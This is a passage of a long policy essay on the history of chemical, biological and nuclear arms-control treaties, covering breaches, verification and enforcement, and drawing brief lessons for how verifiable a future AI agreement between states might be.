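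An episode from July 1944 favours Legro. Churchill asked his military chiefs to study gas attacks on Germany and told them to leave morality out of it, and they advised against the idea for practical reasons. Churchill seems to have felt little stigma, and the chiefs did not need to appeal to it. Price could reply that the practical objections were so strong because of the stigma, but then almost any evidence of unreadiness would support him. Tannenwald's argument about Korea has the same problem.

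The Pacific war is better evidence for Price. American forces did not use gas against Japanese troops in caves and tunnels, where he and Tannenwald think it would have been enormously effective and Japan could not have replied with gas. Until Germany surrendered in May 1945, though, using gas in the Pacific might have led to its use in Europe. Ordinary soldiers were also less opposed to gas than American restraint might suggest. *Military Attitudes on the Chemical Weapons Taboo* analyses a 1944 survey of American enlisted men in Hawaii, in which 24 per cent favoured using chemical weapons first against Japan and another 67 per cent favoured using them in retaliation. Most therefore distinguished between first use and retaliation, the distinction the Geneva Protocol relied on.

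### Iraq's use against Iran and the Kurds

Iran first accused Iraq of using chemical weapons in November 1983, three years into their war. The following March, the UN Secretary-General sent four specialists to investigate. According to the United Nations' *Report of the Specialists Appointed by the Secretary-General* (1984), the specialists had liquid drawn from an unexploded bomb, and laboratories in Sweden and Switzerland identified it as mustard gas, which blisters the skin and lungs. A second sample, which Iranian soldiers had collected, contained the nerve agent tabun, but the specialists did not have time to see the bomb it came from.

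The specialists confirmed only part of what Iran alleged. Iran Chamber Society's *Chemical Warfare In The Iran-Iraq War 1980-1988* describes Iranian claims of at least 14 further attacks within 31 days, with more than 2,200 wounded. In its assessment, one attack was conclusively verified, and the UN evidence made at least six others much more credible. Estimates of Iranian casualties over the whole war vary widely but run into the tens of thousands.

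*Letter dated 30 July 2002*, from the Permanent Mission of Iran to the United Nations, collects the UN's findings. The letter is partisan, but its quotations from UN documents show how the response lagged behind the evidence. In 1984 the Security Council condemned the use of chemical weapons without naming Iraq. In 1986 specialists reported that Iraqi forces had used them, and the Council's statement named Iraq. Iraq's foreign minister dismissed the matter as a secondary issue. In 1987 the specialists found numerous civilian casualties, including a four-year-old girl who died less than two hours after they saw her.

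In March 1988 Iraqi aircraft attacked Halabja, a Kurdish town in Iraq that Iranian troops had just taken. Iran reported about 5,000 dead and more than 7,000 injured. The UN sent one doctor to Iran, who confirmed that patients there had chemical injuries but could not establish who had caused them. Some American officials suggested that Iran shared the blame, partly because some victims seemed to have died of cyanide poisoning, and Iraq was not known to have cyanide weapons. The Trench's *Allegations of Iranian Use of Chemical Weapons in the 1980–88 Gulf War* finds no clear proof that Iraq had such weapons, but notes that Iraq had cyanide for making the nerve agent tabun. An Iraqi court later convicted Ali Hassan al-Majid, who had led the campaign against the Kurds, of ordering the attack.

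That May, the Council condemned the use of chemical weapons in Resolution 612 and said it expected "both sides" to refrain. It also asked states to control exports of the chemicals needed to make the weapons. Two months later, UN specialists found that chemical attacks on Iranians had become more intense and frequent. The Council condemned the attacks in Resolution 620 in August, after the fighting had stopped. Neither resolution imposed sanctions on Iraq.

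The ban on using chemical weapons was clear, and after 1986 there was little doubt that Iraq was breaking it. But the United States was giving Iraq intelligence, France and the Soviet Union were selling it arms, and none of them wanted Iran to win. Investigators repeatedly found violations, but Iraq never faced a penalty that would have made being caught a deterrent.

### What the 1993 convention changed

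Governments signed the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1993, and it took effect in 1997. It bans making and owning chemical weapons as well as using them. Members have to declare their stocks, destroy them and admit inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW). The convention now has 193 members. By July 2023 they had destroyed all their declared stocks, more than 70,000 tonnes.

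The convention defines a chemical weapon mainly by its purpose. Any toxic chemical counts unless its owner intends it for a permitted use, such as industry or medicine, and holds a type and amount that fit that use. This definition closed the gap Germany had used in 1915, because the means of delivery no longer matters. But the same tank of chlorine can be legal at a waterworks and illegal at an air base, so an inspector may have to judge what the owner intends.

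Tear gas had caused a similar dispute. American forces used large amounts of it in Vietnam, and the US government maintained that the Geneva Protocol did not cover it. The Chemical Weapons Convention allows police to use riot-control agents but forbids armies to use them as a method of warfare.

The convention's ban was broader and clearer than the Geneva Protocol's, but it was less self-enforcing because members also gave up the right to reply in kind. Under the protocol, a victim with its own stock of gas could punish a breach by using it. Under the convention, a victim has to rely on sanctions, conventional force, or the Security Council, where any of the five permanent members can block action.

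### Syria and the American red line

In August 2012, during Syria's civil war, President Obama said that his red line would be seeing "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized". The international ban was total, but "a whole bunch" is an amount, so it raised the questions that Schelling thought "no gas" avoided. By June 2013 American officials had concluded that Syrian forces had used sarin, a nerve agent, several times on a small scale, killing 100 to 150 people in all. Obama responded with more help for the rebels but did not use force.

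On 21 August 2013, rockets carrying sarin struck Ghouta, a group of rebel-held suburbs outside Damascus. Estimates of the death toll range from several hundred to more than 1,400. UN inspectors, already in Damascus to investigate earlier allegations, confirmed the use of sarin within weeks, but their mandate did not allow them to say who had fired it. The United States blamed President Bashar al-Assad's government and prepared air strikes. Britain's parliament voted against taking part, and Obama asked Congress for approval that he seemed unlikely to get. "I didn't set a red line, the world set a red line," he said. In *The World's Red Line*, Price (2013) considers this largely true and adds that the attack brought the United States close to acting when more than 100,000 deaths from other weapons had not.

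Russia then offered an alternative to the strikes. Syria joined the convention to avoid them, according to the Associated Press article *Watchdog says dozens of Assad-era chemical weapons found in Syria* (2026). It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, the last of which left the country in June 2014. Critics said Obama had failed to enforce his own line. His defenders answered that the threat had removed far more than bombing could have, since air strikes can't safely destroy scattered stocks of nerve agent. The defenders had the better argument, given what was known in 2014.

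### Chlorine, sarin and the strikes of 2017 and 2018

By then, Syrian helicopters were already dropping barrels of chlorine on rebel areas. Chlorine is used to purify drinking water, so Syria could keep it legally. Anneleen van der Meer, a chemical weapons researcher interviewed in allAfrica's *Sudan's Military Is Accused of Using Chlorine Bombs*, explains that chlorine rarely kills when an army delivers it this imprecisely. But it causes panic and drives people into the open, where conventional weapons can hit them. It also evaporates quickly in the heat, which helps an army avoid detection.

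A joint investigation by the UN and the OPCW attributed chlorine attacks in 2014 and 2015 to Syrian government forces. It also found that the Islamic State group had used mustard gas. On 4 April 2017 sarin killed more than 80 people in the town of Khan Shaykhun. Three days later the United States fired 59 cruise missiles at the air base it believed the attack had come from. In October the joint investigation blamed the Syrian government for the sarin attack, and Russia then blocked the renewal of the investigation's mandate.

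A year later, on 7 April 2018, chlorine killed dozens of people in Douma, near Damascus. The United States, Britain and France bombed three sites within a week. Russia said the attack had been staged, and two former OPCW inspectors disputed the organisation's finding that chlorine was the likely cause. The OPCW's members had meanwhile given it the power to name culprits. In January 2023, nearly five years after the strikes, its investigators reported reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two chlorine cylinders, killing 43 people.

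Reports of chemical attacks became much rarer after the 2018 strikes. The strikes may not be the reason, because by then the government had retaken most of the rebel areas around Damascus.

Western governments used force after two chemical attacks that each killed dozens of people, but responded to many smaller chlorine attacks with protests and sanctions. The written ban still covered any use of chemical weapons, but military punishment had come to depend on the scale of the attack. Syrian commanders could learn roughly where the threshold was, as Altman's theory of red lines would predict.

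### What inspectors found after Assad fell

Rebels overthrew Assad in December 2024, and the new government let the inspectors in. In May 2026 they found dozens of bombs and rockets that Syria had never declared. UN News' *Syria* reports that some were rockets of the type that struck Ghouta, and that the new authorities had handed over more than 60,000 pages of documents. By September Syria had destroyed at least 42 of the bombs, according to Al-Monitor's *Syria destroys 42 bombs in chemical stockpile purge* (2026). Russia's delegate questioned how quickly the OPCW was assigning blame for the finds.

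The removal of 2013–14 was therefore incomplete, and the case for Obama's bargain is weaker than it looked at the time. Syria had declared 26 sites, and the OPCW now believes there may be another 100. From 2014 the inspectors repeatedly said they could not confirm Syria's declaration, and in 2021 the OPCW's members suspended some of Syria's rights, but it took a change of government to get inspectors into the hidden sites.

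### Tear gas in Ukraine

Ukraine accuses Russia of using tear gas to drive its soldiers out of trenches so that Russian forces can shoot them. In March 2025 it reported 6,900 chemical incidents over two years, with more than 2,100 soldiers treated and three dead, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Ukraine provides The Hague with proof of Russian chemical weapons violations* (2025). By November 2026 Ukraine's count had passed 14,000. Outside inspectors have confirmed only a few incidents.

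The best documented case is from September 2024, when a drone dropped a gas grenade on a Ukrainian position. Laboratories approved by the OPCW confirmed that samples from the scene contained CS, a common tear gas. Ukrainian investigators linked the grenade to Russian forces through a video on a pro-Russian Telegram channel, as Quell (2026) reported in *Investigation concludes Russia used tear gas against Ukrainian troops*. The chemical was therefore identified independently, but the attacker was identified by Russia's opponent in the war. After the report came out, 34 countries and the European Union called on Russia to stop, according to Reuters' *Dozens of countries call on Russia*.

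Russia denies the charge and makes similar ones. RIA Novosti's *Россия ждет реакции ОЗХО на нарушения Киевом конвенции о запрете химоружия* (2026) reported Russia's claim that Ukraine had twice used chloropicrin, a choking agent from the First World War, earlier that year. In 2024, the United States had accused Russia of using the same substance. If either accusation is true, at least one side has used more than borderline chemicals.

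### Chlorine in Sudan

The United States has concluded that Sudan's army used chemical weapons in 2024, during its war with the paramilitary Rapid Support Forces. It imposed sanctions in 2025 and added to them in 2026. Sudan denies the charge and set up its own committee to investigate. American diplomats told the OPCW that the committee was no substitute for outside inspection, according to The National's *US demands immediate inspections of Sudan's chemical weapons and warns of consequences* (2026).

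The public evidence is suggestive but incomplete. A team of former OPCW officials interviewed eight witnesses in Kenya. Two described a military aircraft over the al-Jaili oil refinery in September 2024, barrel-like objects and strange odours, after which about 20 workers had trouble breathing. The Leader's *No Seat in The Hague* (2026) reports that the team found the accounts of exposure credible but did not identify the chemical or conclude that anyone had used a weapon. Journalists separately obtained pictures that seemed to show workers turning gas canisters into bombs. In The National's *Chemical weapons experts demand Sudan 'chlorine attack' inquiry* (2026), former investigator Gareth Williams said that making such a device would already break the convention, while Lennie Phillips, another former investigator, thought there was too little information to say whether the army had used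 one.

OPCW members have asked Sudan for clarification under the convention. On 24 November 2026 the organisation's head, Sabrina Dallafior, said Sudan's answers were still not detailed enough.

### Clarity, observability and response

These cases show several ways in which a ban can weaken, and unclear wording explains few of them.

| How the ban weakened | Where the main fault lay |
|---|---|
| Use against people who could not retaliate (Ethiopians, Iraqi Kurds, Syrian civilians) | Response: the victims could not punish the attacker, and stronger states often chose not to |
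| Breaches without punishment (Iraq, 1984–88) | Response: the Security Council knew about the attacks and imposed no penalty |
| Disputed attribution (Halabja, Douma, Sudan) | Observability: experts could often show that people had been exposed long before they could show who was responsible |
| Hidden stocks (Syria, 2014–24) | Observability: inspectors doubted the declaration but could not reach the sites |
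| Chlorine (Syria, Sudan) | Observability, and some lack of clarity: its use as a weapon is plainly illegal, but possession depends on intent |
| Riot-control agents (Vietnam, Ukraine) | Clarity before 1993; since then, mainly observability and response |

The convention forbids armies to attack with chlorine or tear gas, but both remain borderline cases because other governments may not respond to their use. A government caught with either has an innocent explanation ready, and other governments seem less willing to confront it over an attack that kills few people.

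### Does the ban still bind?

Price thinks that even the breaches have helped the ban. In *taboo or not taboo* (Price, 2013), he argued that the Ghouta attack was reinforcing the ban because both sides denied responsibility and most of the world condemned the attack. In an interview for BackStory's *Rules of Engagement*, he made the same point about earlier users of chemical weapons, who marked the practice as aberrant by refusing to admit to it.

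Denial alone is weak evidence of the norm's strength, because governments also deny torture and massacres while continuing to commit them. A commentary in War on the Rocks argues that the norm depends on a hierarchy of victims, with much stronger reactions when the victims are Western. The muted response to Halabja supports this, and so does the response to Sudan. The United States has imposed sanctions, but nobody has threatened Sudan with force as Obama threatened Syria. The New York Sun's *Sudanese Forces Return to Khartoum Despite Crossing Red Line* says the government has faced few or no repercussions, which is too strong given the sanctions.

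Better evidence for Price is that governments stopped defending gas as an acceptable weapon. In 1915 Germans argued that it was no worse than shellfire, and in the 1920s an American senator told colleagues that it was more humane than bayonets. Iraq made no such argument. It admitted using gas only in the last year of the war, and even then said it supported the general rule and was defending its territory. Syria, Russia and Sudan have all denied the charges against them.

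The ban also seems to have changed how armies use chemicals. Syria gave up most of its nerve agents and turned largely to chlorine, which kills far fewer people. An army that must be able to deny an attack can't easily use gas on the scale of the First World War. Duck of Minerva suggests a less flattering reason for this restraint too, which is that powerful states support the ban partly because chemical weapons let the weak threaten the strong. If so, the ban lasts where it suits the states best able to enforce it, and its survival is weaker evidence that limits based on kind rather than degree hold in general.

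### What followed the first breach

The claim that there is nowhere else to stop once a line is broken is partly right within a war. The first chlorine attack, in 1915, led both sides to use gas within months. Iraq used gas first against soldiers and later against civilians, more often and more intensely each year.

The use of chemical weapons did not spread from one war to the next in the same way. Italy's attacks in Ethiopia did not make gas normal in Europe in 1939, and Iraq had a large chemical arsenal in 1991 but did not use it against the American-led coalition. Governments observed other limits, which were less simple than "no gas" and which nobody had negotiated. Some used gas only on people who could not retaliate, some kept to chlorine or tear gas, and Syria mostly kept its attacks too small to provoke air strikes.

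This counts against the strongest form of the claim, but nearly all of the evidence comes from one-sided wars. Ethiopia, the Kurds and the Syrian rebels had no comparable weapons to retaliate with, so their attackers could stop wherever they liked, whether or not the other side recognised the limit. In the First World War, both sides could make gas, and they found no lasting limit short of general use. If the United States or China broke an AI agreement between them, the situation would be more like that war, because the other could respond in kind.

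Ukraine may be the exception. Russia and Ukraine both have large chemical industries, and Ukraine dates the first cases of tear gas use to 2022. French troops had tried tear gas in 1914, several months before the chlorine attack at Ypres, and fear of a similar escalation is one reason the convention bans riot-control agents in warfare. Yet after more than four years of alleged use in Ukraine, neither side has accused the other of large attacks with nerve agents or mustard gas. Tear gas may have become a second stopping place in that war, although both armies may simply find drones and artillery more useful.

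## The secret Soviet biological weapons programme

The Soviet Union ran the largest biological weapons programme in history for nearly twenty years after promising to have no such weapons. It violated the ban inside laboratories and factories, where outsiders could see much less than they can after a gas attack, which leaves victims and sometimes an unexploded bomb for inspectors to sample.

### What the convention forbids

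In November 1969 President Nixon ended the American programme to develop biological weapons for attack. Britain, which had already given up its own, proposed a treaty. The Biological Weapons Convention opened for signature in April 1972 and took effect in March 1975. Its members promise never to develop, make, stockpile or keep germs or toxins unless a peaceful use, such as preventing disease or protecting people from it, justifies the type and amount. They also give up the equipment for spreading them as weapons, and must destroy or convert to peaceful use whatever they already own.

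The ban on biological weapons is a limit of kind, but as with chemical weapons, the kind depends on purpose. ICRC's *The Biological Weapons Convention* points out that the ban on germs and toxins is not absolute. A laboratory may grow anthrax to test a vaccine, and whether its stock is allowed depends partly on the amount. A factory that fills bombs with anthrax clearly breaks the ban, but it is much harder to tell whether a scientist does if she makes a germ resistant to antibiotics and says she is studying how to treat it.

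According to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union* (Leitenberg, 2014), the British draft of the treaty also banned research and provided for on-site inspection, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed both when they negotiated the final text. Unlike the later chemical weapons convention, the biological one still has no inspectors. Its members have exchanged yearly declarations since 1987, but these are not legally binding and many governments don't send them.

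### Behind civilian institutes

The Soviet Union had worked on biological weapons since 1928 but had achieved little success by the late 1960s. One of its scientists, Igor Domaradskij, claimed that the military command had considered closing the programme. Instead, the leadership approved a massive expansion at the end of 1971 and signed the convention a few months later.

A secret order created Biopreparat, an organisation civilian in name but reporting to the military. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program and Its Legacy in Today's Russia* (Zilinskas, 2016) lists the cover story as one of the six factors behind the Soviet decision. The country already had a large industry that used microbes to make medicines and dietary supplements, so more microbiology institutes needed little explanation.

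Leitenberg counts 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, divided among Biopreparat and the ministries of defence, agriculture and health, plus a test site on an island in the Aral Sea. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, a Strategic Studies Quarterly review of the history he wrote with Raymond Zilinskas, puts the staff at 65,000. The scientists tried to engineer germs that would resist antibiotics, get past vaccines and escape detection. By 1990 they had tested 13 agents and the means of delivering them, although the stockpiled weapons still contained unmodified strains.

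At least seven or eight plants were ready to start making thousands of tonnes of these agents within a year of an order. A government with such plants needs few finished weapons in peacetime, so inspectors who only counted stocks would have missed much of the threat.

The purpose of the weapons is less certain. The military's documents remain classified, and even Biopreparat's managers were not cleared to know the war plans. Those who talked to Leitenberg and Zilinskas could offer only educated guesses, and many thought the target was China, whose population was so much larger. Zilinskas suggests other possible uses, such as sickening the defenders of NATO's ports and airfields, or spreading smallpox among Americans who had survived a nuclear war. The smallpox suggestion is hard to reconcile with the equipment Leitenberg describes. The sprayers and small bombs were made for medium-range aircraft,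 which could reach Europe and China but no part of the continental United States except Alaska.

### Anthrax at Sverdlovsk

In 1979 anthrax spores escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk, now Yekaterinburg, and the wind carried them over part of the city and six villages. At least 68 people died. Officials blamed the deaths on tainted meat. The army closed the plant and moved production to Kazakhstan.

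The story was plausible. Zilinskas reports that anthrax killed 3,500 farm animals in the Soviet Union in 1960, even after mass vaccination, so people could well have caught it from meat. The US government suspected a weapons accident, and in 1984 it formally accused the Soviet Union of running an offensive programme. Many well-informed people were unconvinced. *A New Approach to Compliance with the CBW Treaties* (1988), in the journal of the Federation of American Scientists, called the evidence "largely discredited". It also rejected a separate American charge that the Soviet Union was involved in toxin attacks in Afghanistan and Southeast Asia. The weakness of that charge probably made the stronger one harder to believe.

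The dispute over Sverdlovsk ended only after the Soviet Union collapsed. The Moscow Times' *Anthrax Probe Points to Military Lab* describes how Russian and American researchers, who interviewed survivors over two years and had access to public health records, traced the outbreak to the military site. The American government had been right about the source, but the critics' doubts had been reasonable given what anyone could check at the time.

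### Defectors and denials

In late October 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, the director of a leading Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain and described the whole system. *Cracking open the Soviet biological weapons system, 1990* (Hoffman, 2010) publishes Kremlin papers that show how officials prepared for the questions they now expected. That December they decided to keep blaming contaminated meat for the Sverdlovsk anthrax outbreak. In January the Foreign Ministry proposed telling the West that Sverdlovsk was under investigation, and perhaps exchanging some information. The defence minister, Dmitri Yazov, objected that this would contradict every Soviet claim never to have had biological weapons. A day later the Foreign Ministry withdrew its "unfortunate ambiguous wording".

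The American and British ambassadors delivered a joint protest on 14 May 1990. The next day Lev Zaikov, who oversaw military industry for the Politburo, sent Mikhail Gorbachev a very selective account of the programme. Hoffman considers Gorbachev's role before that letter unclear, but Leitenberg says the Politburo had begun discussing the programme in 1986, and that its papers prove Gorbachev knew of the programme while denying it to President Bush and Margaret Thatcher. On either view, Gorbachev knew something about the programme by that summer, when his foreign minister told the American secretary of state, "We have no biological weapons."

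Western governments were also cautious. Bush did not raise Pasechnik's revelations when he met Gorbachev at Malta in December 1989, while the future of Germany was undecided. By Leitenberg's count, American and British leaders and officials pressed Moscow to stop as many as fifteen times between May 1990 and July 1991, without success. American and British experts first visited some of the sites in January 1991, and the visit made them more suspicious.

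Other defectors followed, including the best known, Ken Alibek, Biopreparat's first deputy chief until 1992. Other evidence supports his account of the programme's huge scale. He also wrote of germ warheads for intercontinental missiles, but Leitenberg found no evidence that the Soviet Union had any. Much of the history depends on such witnesses, and Ludgate (2012), in *Book Review / The Soviet Biological Weapons Program*, warns that the primary sources are few and often flawed.

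### Yeltsin's admission and the failed inspections

In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, Russia's first president, admitted under American pressure that the programme had existed and ordered it to end, but he let the officials who had run it keep their posts. That September, after more defectors said the work was continuing, Russia signed a Trilateral Statement with the United States and Britain, promising them access to the Defence Ministry's biological sites.

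Leitenberg says that Russian negotiators obstructed the talks between 1993 and 1996 until they failed, and that Yeltsin had long since lost interest. Outsiders did get into the former Biopreparat and agriculture sites, because the United States and the European Union were paying to convert them to civilian work. This funding secured access that a signed promise had not, but only at institutes that needed the money. The three main military laboratories stayed closed to outsiders. After Vladimir Putin became acting president in 1999, Russia returned to saying that all the Soviet work had been defensive.

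### Why the Soviet government cheated

Many Soviet scientists believed that the Americans were cheating too. The KGB told them so in mandatory briefings. In 1972 the Soviet health minister visited former American weapons laboratories that were becoming a cancer research centre, and complained that the visit was superficial.

The United States had encouraged this belief. From 1965 the FBI and the army fed Soviet intelligence false information about American weapons research. After Nixon's decision they used a double agent to tell Moscow that the programme was secretly continuing. Other parts of the American government learned of this in early 1971, and the messages stopped by the middle of that year.

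Whether the deception mattered is disputed. Bangor Daily News' *Book details Soviet plans for germ warfare* (2012) quotes Leitenberg and Zilinskas as writing that it "may have led to the massive expansion" of Soviet work on anthrax. Leitenberg later concluded, from interviews with former officials and scientists, that it did not affect the decision to violate the treaty. Both claims could be true, since false reports could have influenced what the Soviets made without affecting their decision to cheat. Zilinskas thinks senior intelligence officers must have known the American programme was over, so the fear was probably more sincere among laboratory scientists than among senior officials.

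Institutional interests explain more. For decades Stalin and Khrushchev had backed Trofim Lysenko, an agronomist who rejected genetics, and Soviet biology had fallen far behind. Yuri Ovchinnikov, an ambitious chemist who advised the Politburo, wanted money to catch up. In a possibly apocryphal quotation, he said that nobody in the Central Committee would pay for ten new drugs, "But offer one weapon and you'll get full support." Most of the former weapons scientists Leitenberg and Zilinskas interviewed thought Ovchinnikov had done the most to win that support. His military ally was General Yefim Smirnov, who ran the existing programme and had to defend it against colleagues who thought nuclear weapons had made it pointless. Leonid Brezhnev left most military decisions to the generals.

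The two-state example at the start treated each government as a single player comparing gains with losses. But in Moscow, the people who gained from the breach were not the ones who would have to answer for it abroad, and because the programme was secret, hardly anyone who might have objected knew about it.

The risk also looked small. Zilinskas lists the good chance of keeping the programme secret among the reasons for the decision, and discovery would have done the Soviet Union little harm. In Telser's account, the injured party responds to a breach by ending the agreement. But the United States had given up its biological weapons before there was a treaty, partly because it saw little military use for them, so it was unlikely to start making them again as a punishment. The convention itself therefore gave the Americans almost nothing to withhold, though a breach could still damage the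 Soviet Union's reputation and its other negotiations.

### What the ban still achieved

Hiding the weapons made them less useful. A government can't deter an enemy with weapons it claims not to have, and Zilinskas counts this lost deterrence as a drawback of the secrecy. He also says that the programme was more highly classified than the nuclear one because it was about to become illegal, and that very few officers on the General Staff knew of it. This probably made it hard to prepare the army to use the weapons.

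The convention was only one reason for the secrecy. In 1938, long before the convention existed, Marshal Voroshilov announced that the Soviet Union was "fully prepared" to use gas and germs if its enemies did, and the Kremlin considered the remark a gross indiscretion. Secrecy also had military advantages, because an enemy wouldn't vaccinate against a weapon it didn't expect. The ban may even have made a hidden arsenal more valuable by leading other countries to disarm.

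Still, the ban gave the Americans and British legal grounds for their protest in 1990, and gave Soviet officials a reason to lie about an arsenal they might otherwise have bargained over openly. It seems to have limited the Soviet government's ability to threaten others with biological weapons far more than its ability to make them.

### The latest findings on Russia

The US State Department (2025) concluded in its compliance report for 2024 that Russia still has an offensive programme and that the Soviet one was "absorbed, not dismantled". It cited costly renovations at a military institute in Sergiyev Posad that once turned viruses into weapons, and said Russia had never disclosed its military sites in its yearly declarations. The US and Russia held no talks on the subject in 2024.

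The public report does not include the intelligence behind these conclusions, and a purely defensive virus laboratory would also need renovating. On Iran, the State Department admits it has difficulty distinguishing some permitted research from prohibited research.

Russia makes accusations of its own. In September 2026 its deputy foreign minister, Sergei Ryabkov, told RIA Novosti and other media that Washington and Kyiv had not answered Russia's questions about biological laboratories in Ukraine. In June the departing American intelligence chief, Tulsi Gabbard, had published material describing about 40 American laboratories there that studied pathogens. Studying pathogens is legal, so the material doesn't establish a breach, and the UN said in 2022 that it had no evidence of one. Such a dispute does not automatically bring in inspectors, and in November 2022 the Security Council rejected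 Russia's proposal for an investigation.

### A clear line that outsiders could not see

Soviet officials went to such lengths to hide a factory for weapons-grade anthrax because they knew it broke the convention, so the convention's wording did not cause this failure. A clear rule helps only with violations that the other side sees. In the two-state example, a rival that saw only 5 per cent of violations each year could not deter cheating, however clear the rule was.

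Some AI activities would be about as hard to detect. To find out whether a model can help someone make a pathogen, researchers have to draw that ability out of it, whether they mean to block it or use it. A model trained to find software flaws is useful to both defenders and attackers. AI systems that carry out AI research can run on the same chips as systems that answer customers' questions, and nobody outside the building could tell which the chips were running. A ban on AI-led research might therefore be as clear as the ban on biological weapons and as easy to break in secret.

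Other activities leave larger traces. A government that builds a huge data centre has to buy chips, put up buildings and find a lot of electricity. An AI system that attacks another country's networks leaves evidence with the victim, as a gas attack does. But seeing a data centre shows only how much computing it could do, not what it is used for. Biopreparat's institutes were also in plain view, under a civilian name, while the work inside them was secret.

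People who had worked in the programme eventually exposed it. But although it employed tens of thousands of people, the first of them defected only seventeen years after the convention was signed. An AI developer that left most of its research to AI systems would have far fewer people who could reveal what it was doing.

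## Numerical arms limits compared with outright bans

The Soviet biological weapons programme shows that a government can break a clear ban for years if outsiders can't inspect its facilities. A numerical limit might have failed just as badly. Treaties on warships, missiles, tanks, landmines and nuclear tests allow a rough comparison of the two approaches. Some set ceilings and others banned a whole class of weapon, and outsiders could check compliance with some far more easily than with others.

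| Treaty | Limit | Main means of checking | Breaches and disputes | How long it lasted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Ceilings on battleship and carrier tonnage | Spies and press reports | Some overweight ships | 1923–36; Japan gave notice in 1934 |
| SALT I, 1972, and SALT II, 1979 | Ceilings on missile launchers and bombers | Satellites | Quarrels over new missile types and coded test signals | Largely observed until 1986 |
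| Conventional Forces in Europe, 1990 | Ceilings on tanks, artillery, aircraft and other arms | Inspections and data exchange | Soviet reclassified units; Russian excess in the Caucasus | In force from 1992; Russia suspended it in 2007 and left in 2023 |
| New START, 2010 | Ceilings on warheads and launchers | Inspections, data exchange, satellites | Russia refused inspections from 2022 | 2011–26 |
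| Threshold Test Ban, 1974 | Ceiling of 150 kilotons per test | Seismic stations; on-site measurement after 1990 | American charges of Soviet cheating, probably wrong | Observed from the 1970s; in force since 1990 |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | Ban on ground-launched missiles of intermediate range | Inspections until 2001, satellites | Russian cruise missile | 1988–2019 |
| Mine Ban Convention, 1997 | Ban on anti-personnel mines | Members' own reports | Yemeni forces laid mines in 2011 | In force since 1999; five European members left in 2025–26 |
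| Comprehensive Test Ban, 1996 | Ban on all nuclear explosions | Worldwide monitoring stations | Disputes over very small tests | Never in force; the major powers have mostly observed it |

Nine treaties are too few for averages to mean much, and their dates make some look more successful than they were. SALT II never took effect, and the treaty on conventional forces was failing for sixteen years before Russia formally left it.

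### How the ceilings ended

The Washington treaty allowed the United States and Britain 525,000 tons of battleships each and Japan 315,000, a ratio of 5:5:3. It had no inspectors. Battleships took years to build, usually in the open, and *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman 2019) reports that the British Admiralty thought inspection unnecessary because nobody could doubt how many ships a rival had or how large their guns were. Spies couldn't tell if a ship was slightly over its permitted tonnage, but governments thought small excesses hardly mattered. The treaty also limited the size of each cruiser but not the number, so navies built more cruisers until a 1930 treaty capped the number too. Japan's navy resented the ratio, and in December 1934 the Japanese government gave notice that it would leave.

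SALT I froze the number of missile launchers, which satellites could count, but it did not limit the warheads on each missile. Both superpowers put several warheads on a missile, and their arsenals kept growing. In 1986 President Reagan, citing Soviet violations, went over the SALT II ceiling.

The treaty on conventional forces in Europe had more loopholes, because it covered tens of thousands of small, mobile weapons. Before signing, the Soviet Union moved a huge quantity of equipment east of the Urals, where the treaty didn't apply. It then transferred three army divisions to the navy and claimed that their tanks no longer counted. The other members refused to accept this, and Moscow backed down in 1991. When Russia exceeded its ceiling in the Caucasus in 1995, during the first Chechen war, the members redrew the restricted zone and the treaty stayed in force. Russia suspended it in 2007,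 after NATO expanded eastwards and during a dispute over Russian troops in Georgia and Moldova.

New START allowed the United States and Russia 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, on no more than 700 deployed missiles and bombers. Each side could make up to 18 inspections a year. According to Outlook India's *Can Trump Bring China and Russia Together for a New Nuclear Arms Treaty?* (2026), the pandemic halted inspections in 2020 and Russia's invasion of Ukraine disrupted them further, so both governments had to rely largely on their own intelligence. In 2023 Russia suspended its participation but said it would keep to the numerical limits.

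New START expired in February 2026. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mentioned a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months while the two sides talked. Russia says the United States never answered its offer to keep the warhead ceilings for another year, according to VietNamNet's *Nga cảnh báo về khoảng trống nguy hiểm trong kiểm soát*. The Trump administration wants China in any new treaty, but China, which has a much smaller arsenal, says it is too early. The agreement Trump, Putin and Xi reached when they met in Shenzhen in November is far short of a limit. They agreed on the need to reduce nuclear risks, as Blinova (2026) reported in *Russian Nuclear Arsenal Remains Vital to National Security Amid EU Militarization* for the Russian state outlet Sputnik.

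Contrary to the argument about sliding, none of these ceilings collapsed through a series of small excesses. Governments mostly stayed near the limit and expanded whatever the treaty didn't count, and when they no longer wanted to be bound, they left openly. The Caucasus comes closest to gradual erosion, but the adjustment there probably prolonged the treaty. The treaty survived this violation, and Egel and Vaynman argue in War on the Rocks that people often misunderstand the effects of violations.

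### Two bans

The INF Treaty banned ground-launched missiles with ranges between 500 and 5,500 kilometres, so it used numbers to define the class of weapon it banned. Negotiators had first discussed letting each side keep 100 warheads outside Europe. Banning them all made the treaty easier to check, because any such missile would be a breach and nobody would have to count them. The two sides destroyed 2,692 missiles, more than two-thirds of them Soviet.

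In 2014 the United States accused Russia of testing a forbidden cruise missile. Russia later said that the missile could fly only 480 kilometres, 20 kilometres below the treaty's threshold. American intelligence officials said Russia had first flown the missile well beyond 500 kilometres from a fixed launcher, which the treaty allowed for missiles meant for ships or aircraft. Russia had then flown it a shorter distance from a mobile launcher. According to the officials, the two tests together allowed Russia to develop a mobile missile with a forbidden range. On this account, what looked like a ban on a whole kind of missile had a borderline case because the ban was defined by a number.

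The United States left the Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty in August 2019, partly because China had never joined and had many missiles of the kind the treaty banned. About two weeks later, it tested a ground-launched cruise missile that flew more than 500 kilometres. The United States and Russia did not negotiate a looser limit to replace the ban, which is what Schelling's theory predicts when a ban is broken. Russia did say it would not deploy such missiles first, but in August 2025 it said it no longer felt bound by that promise.

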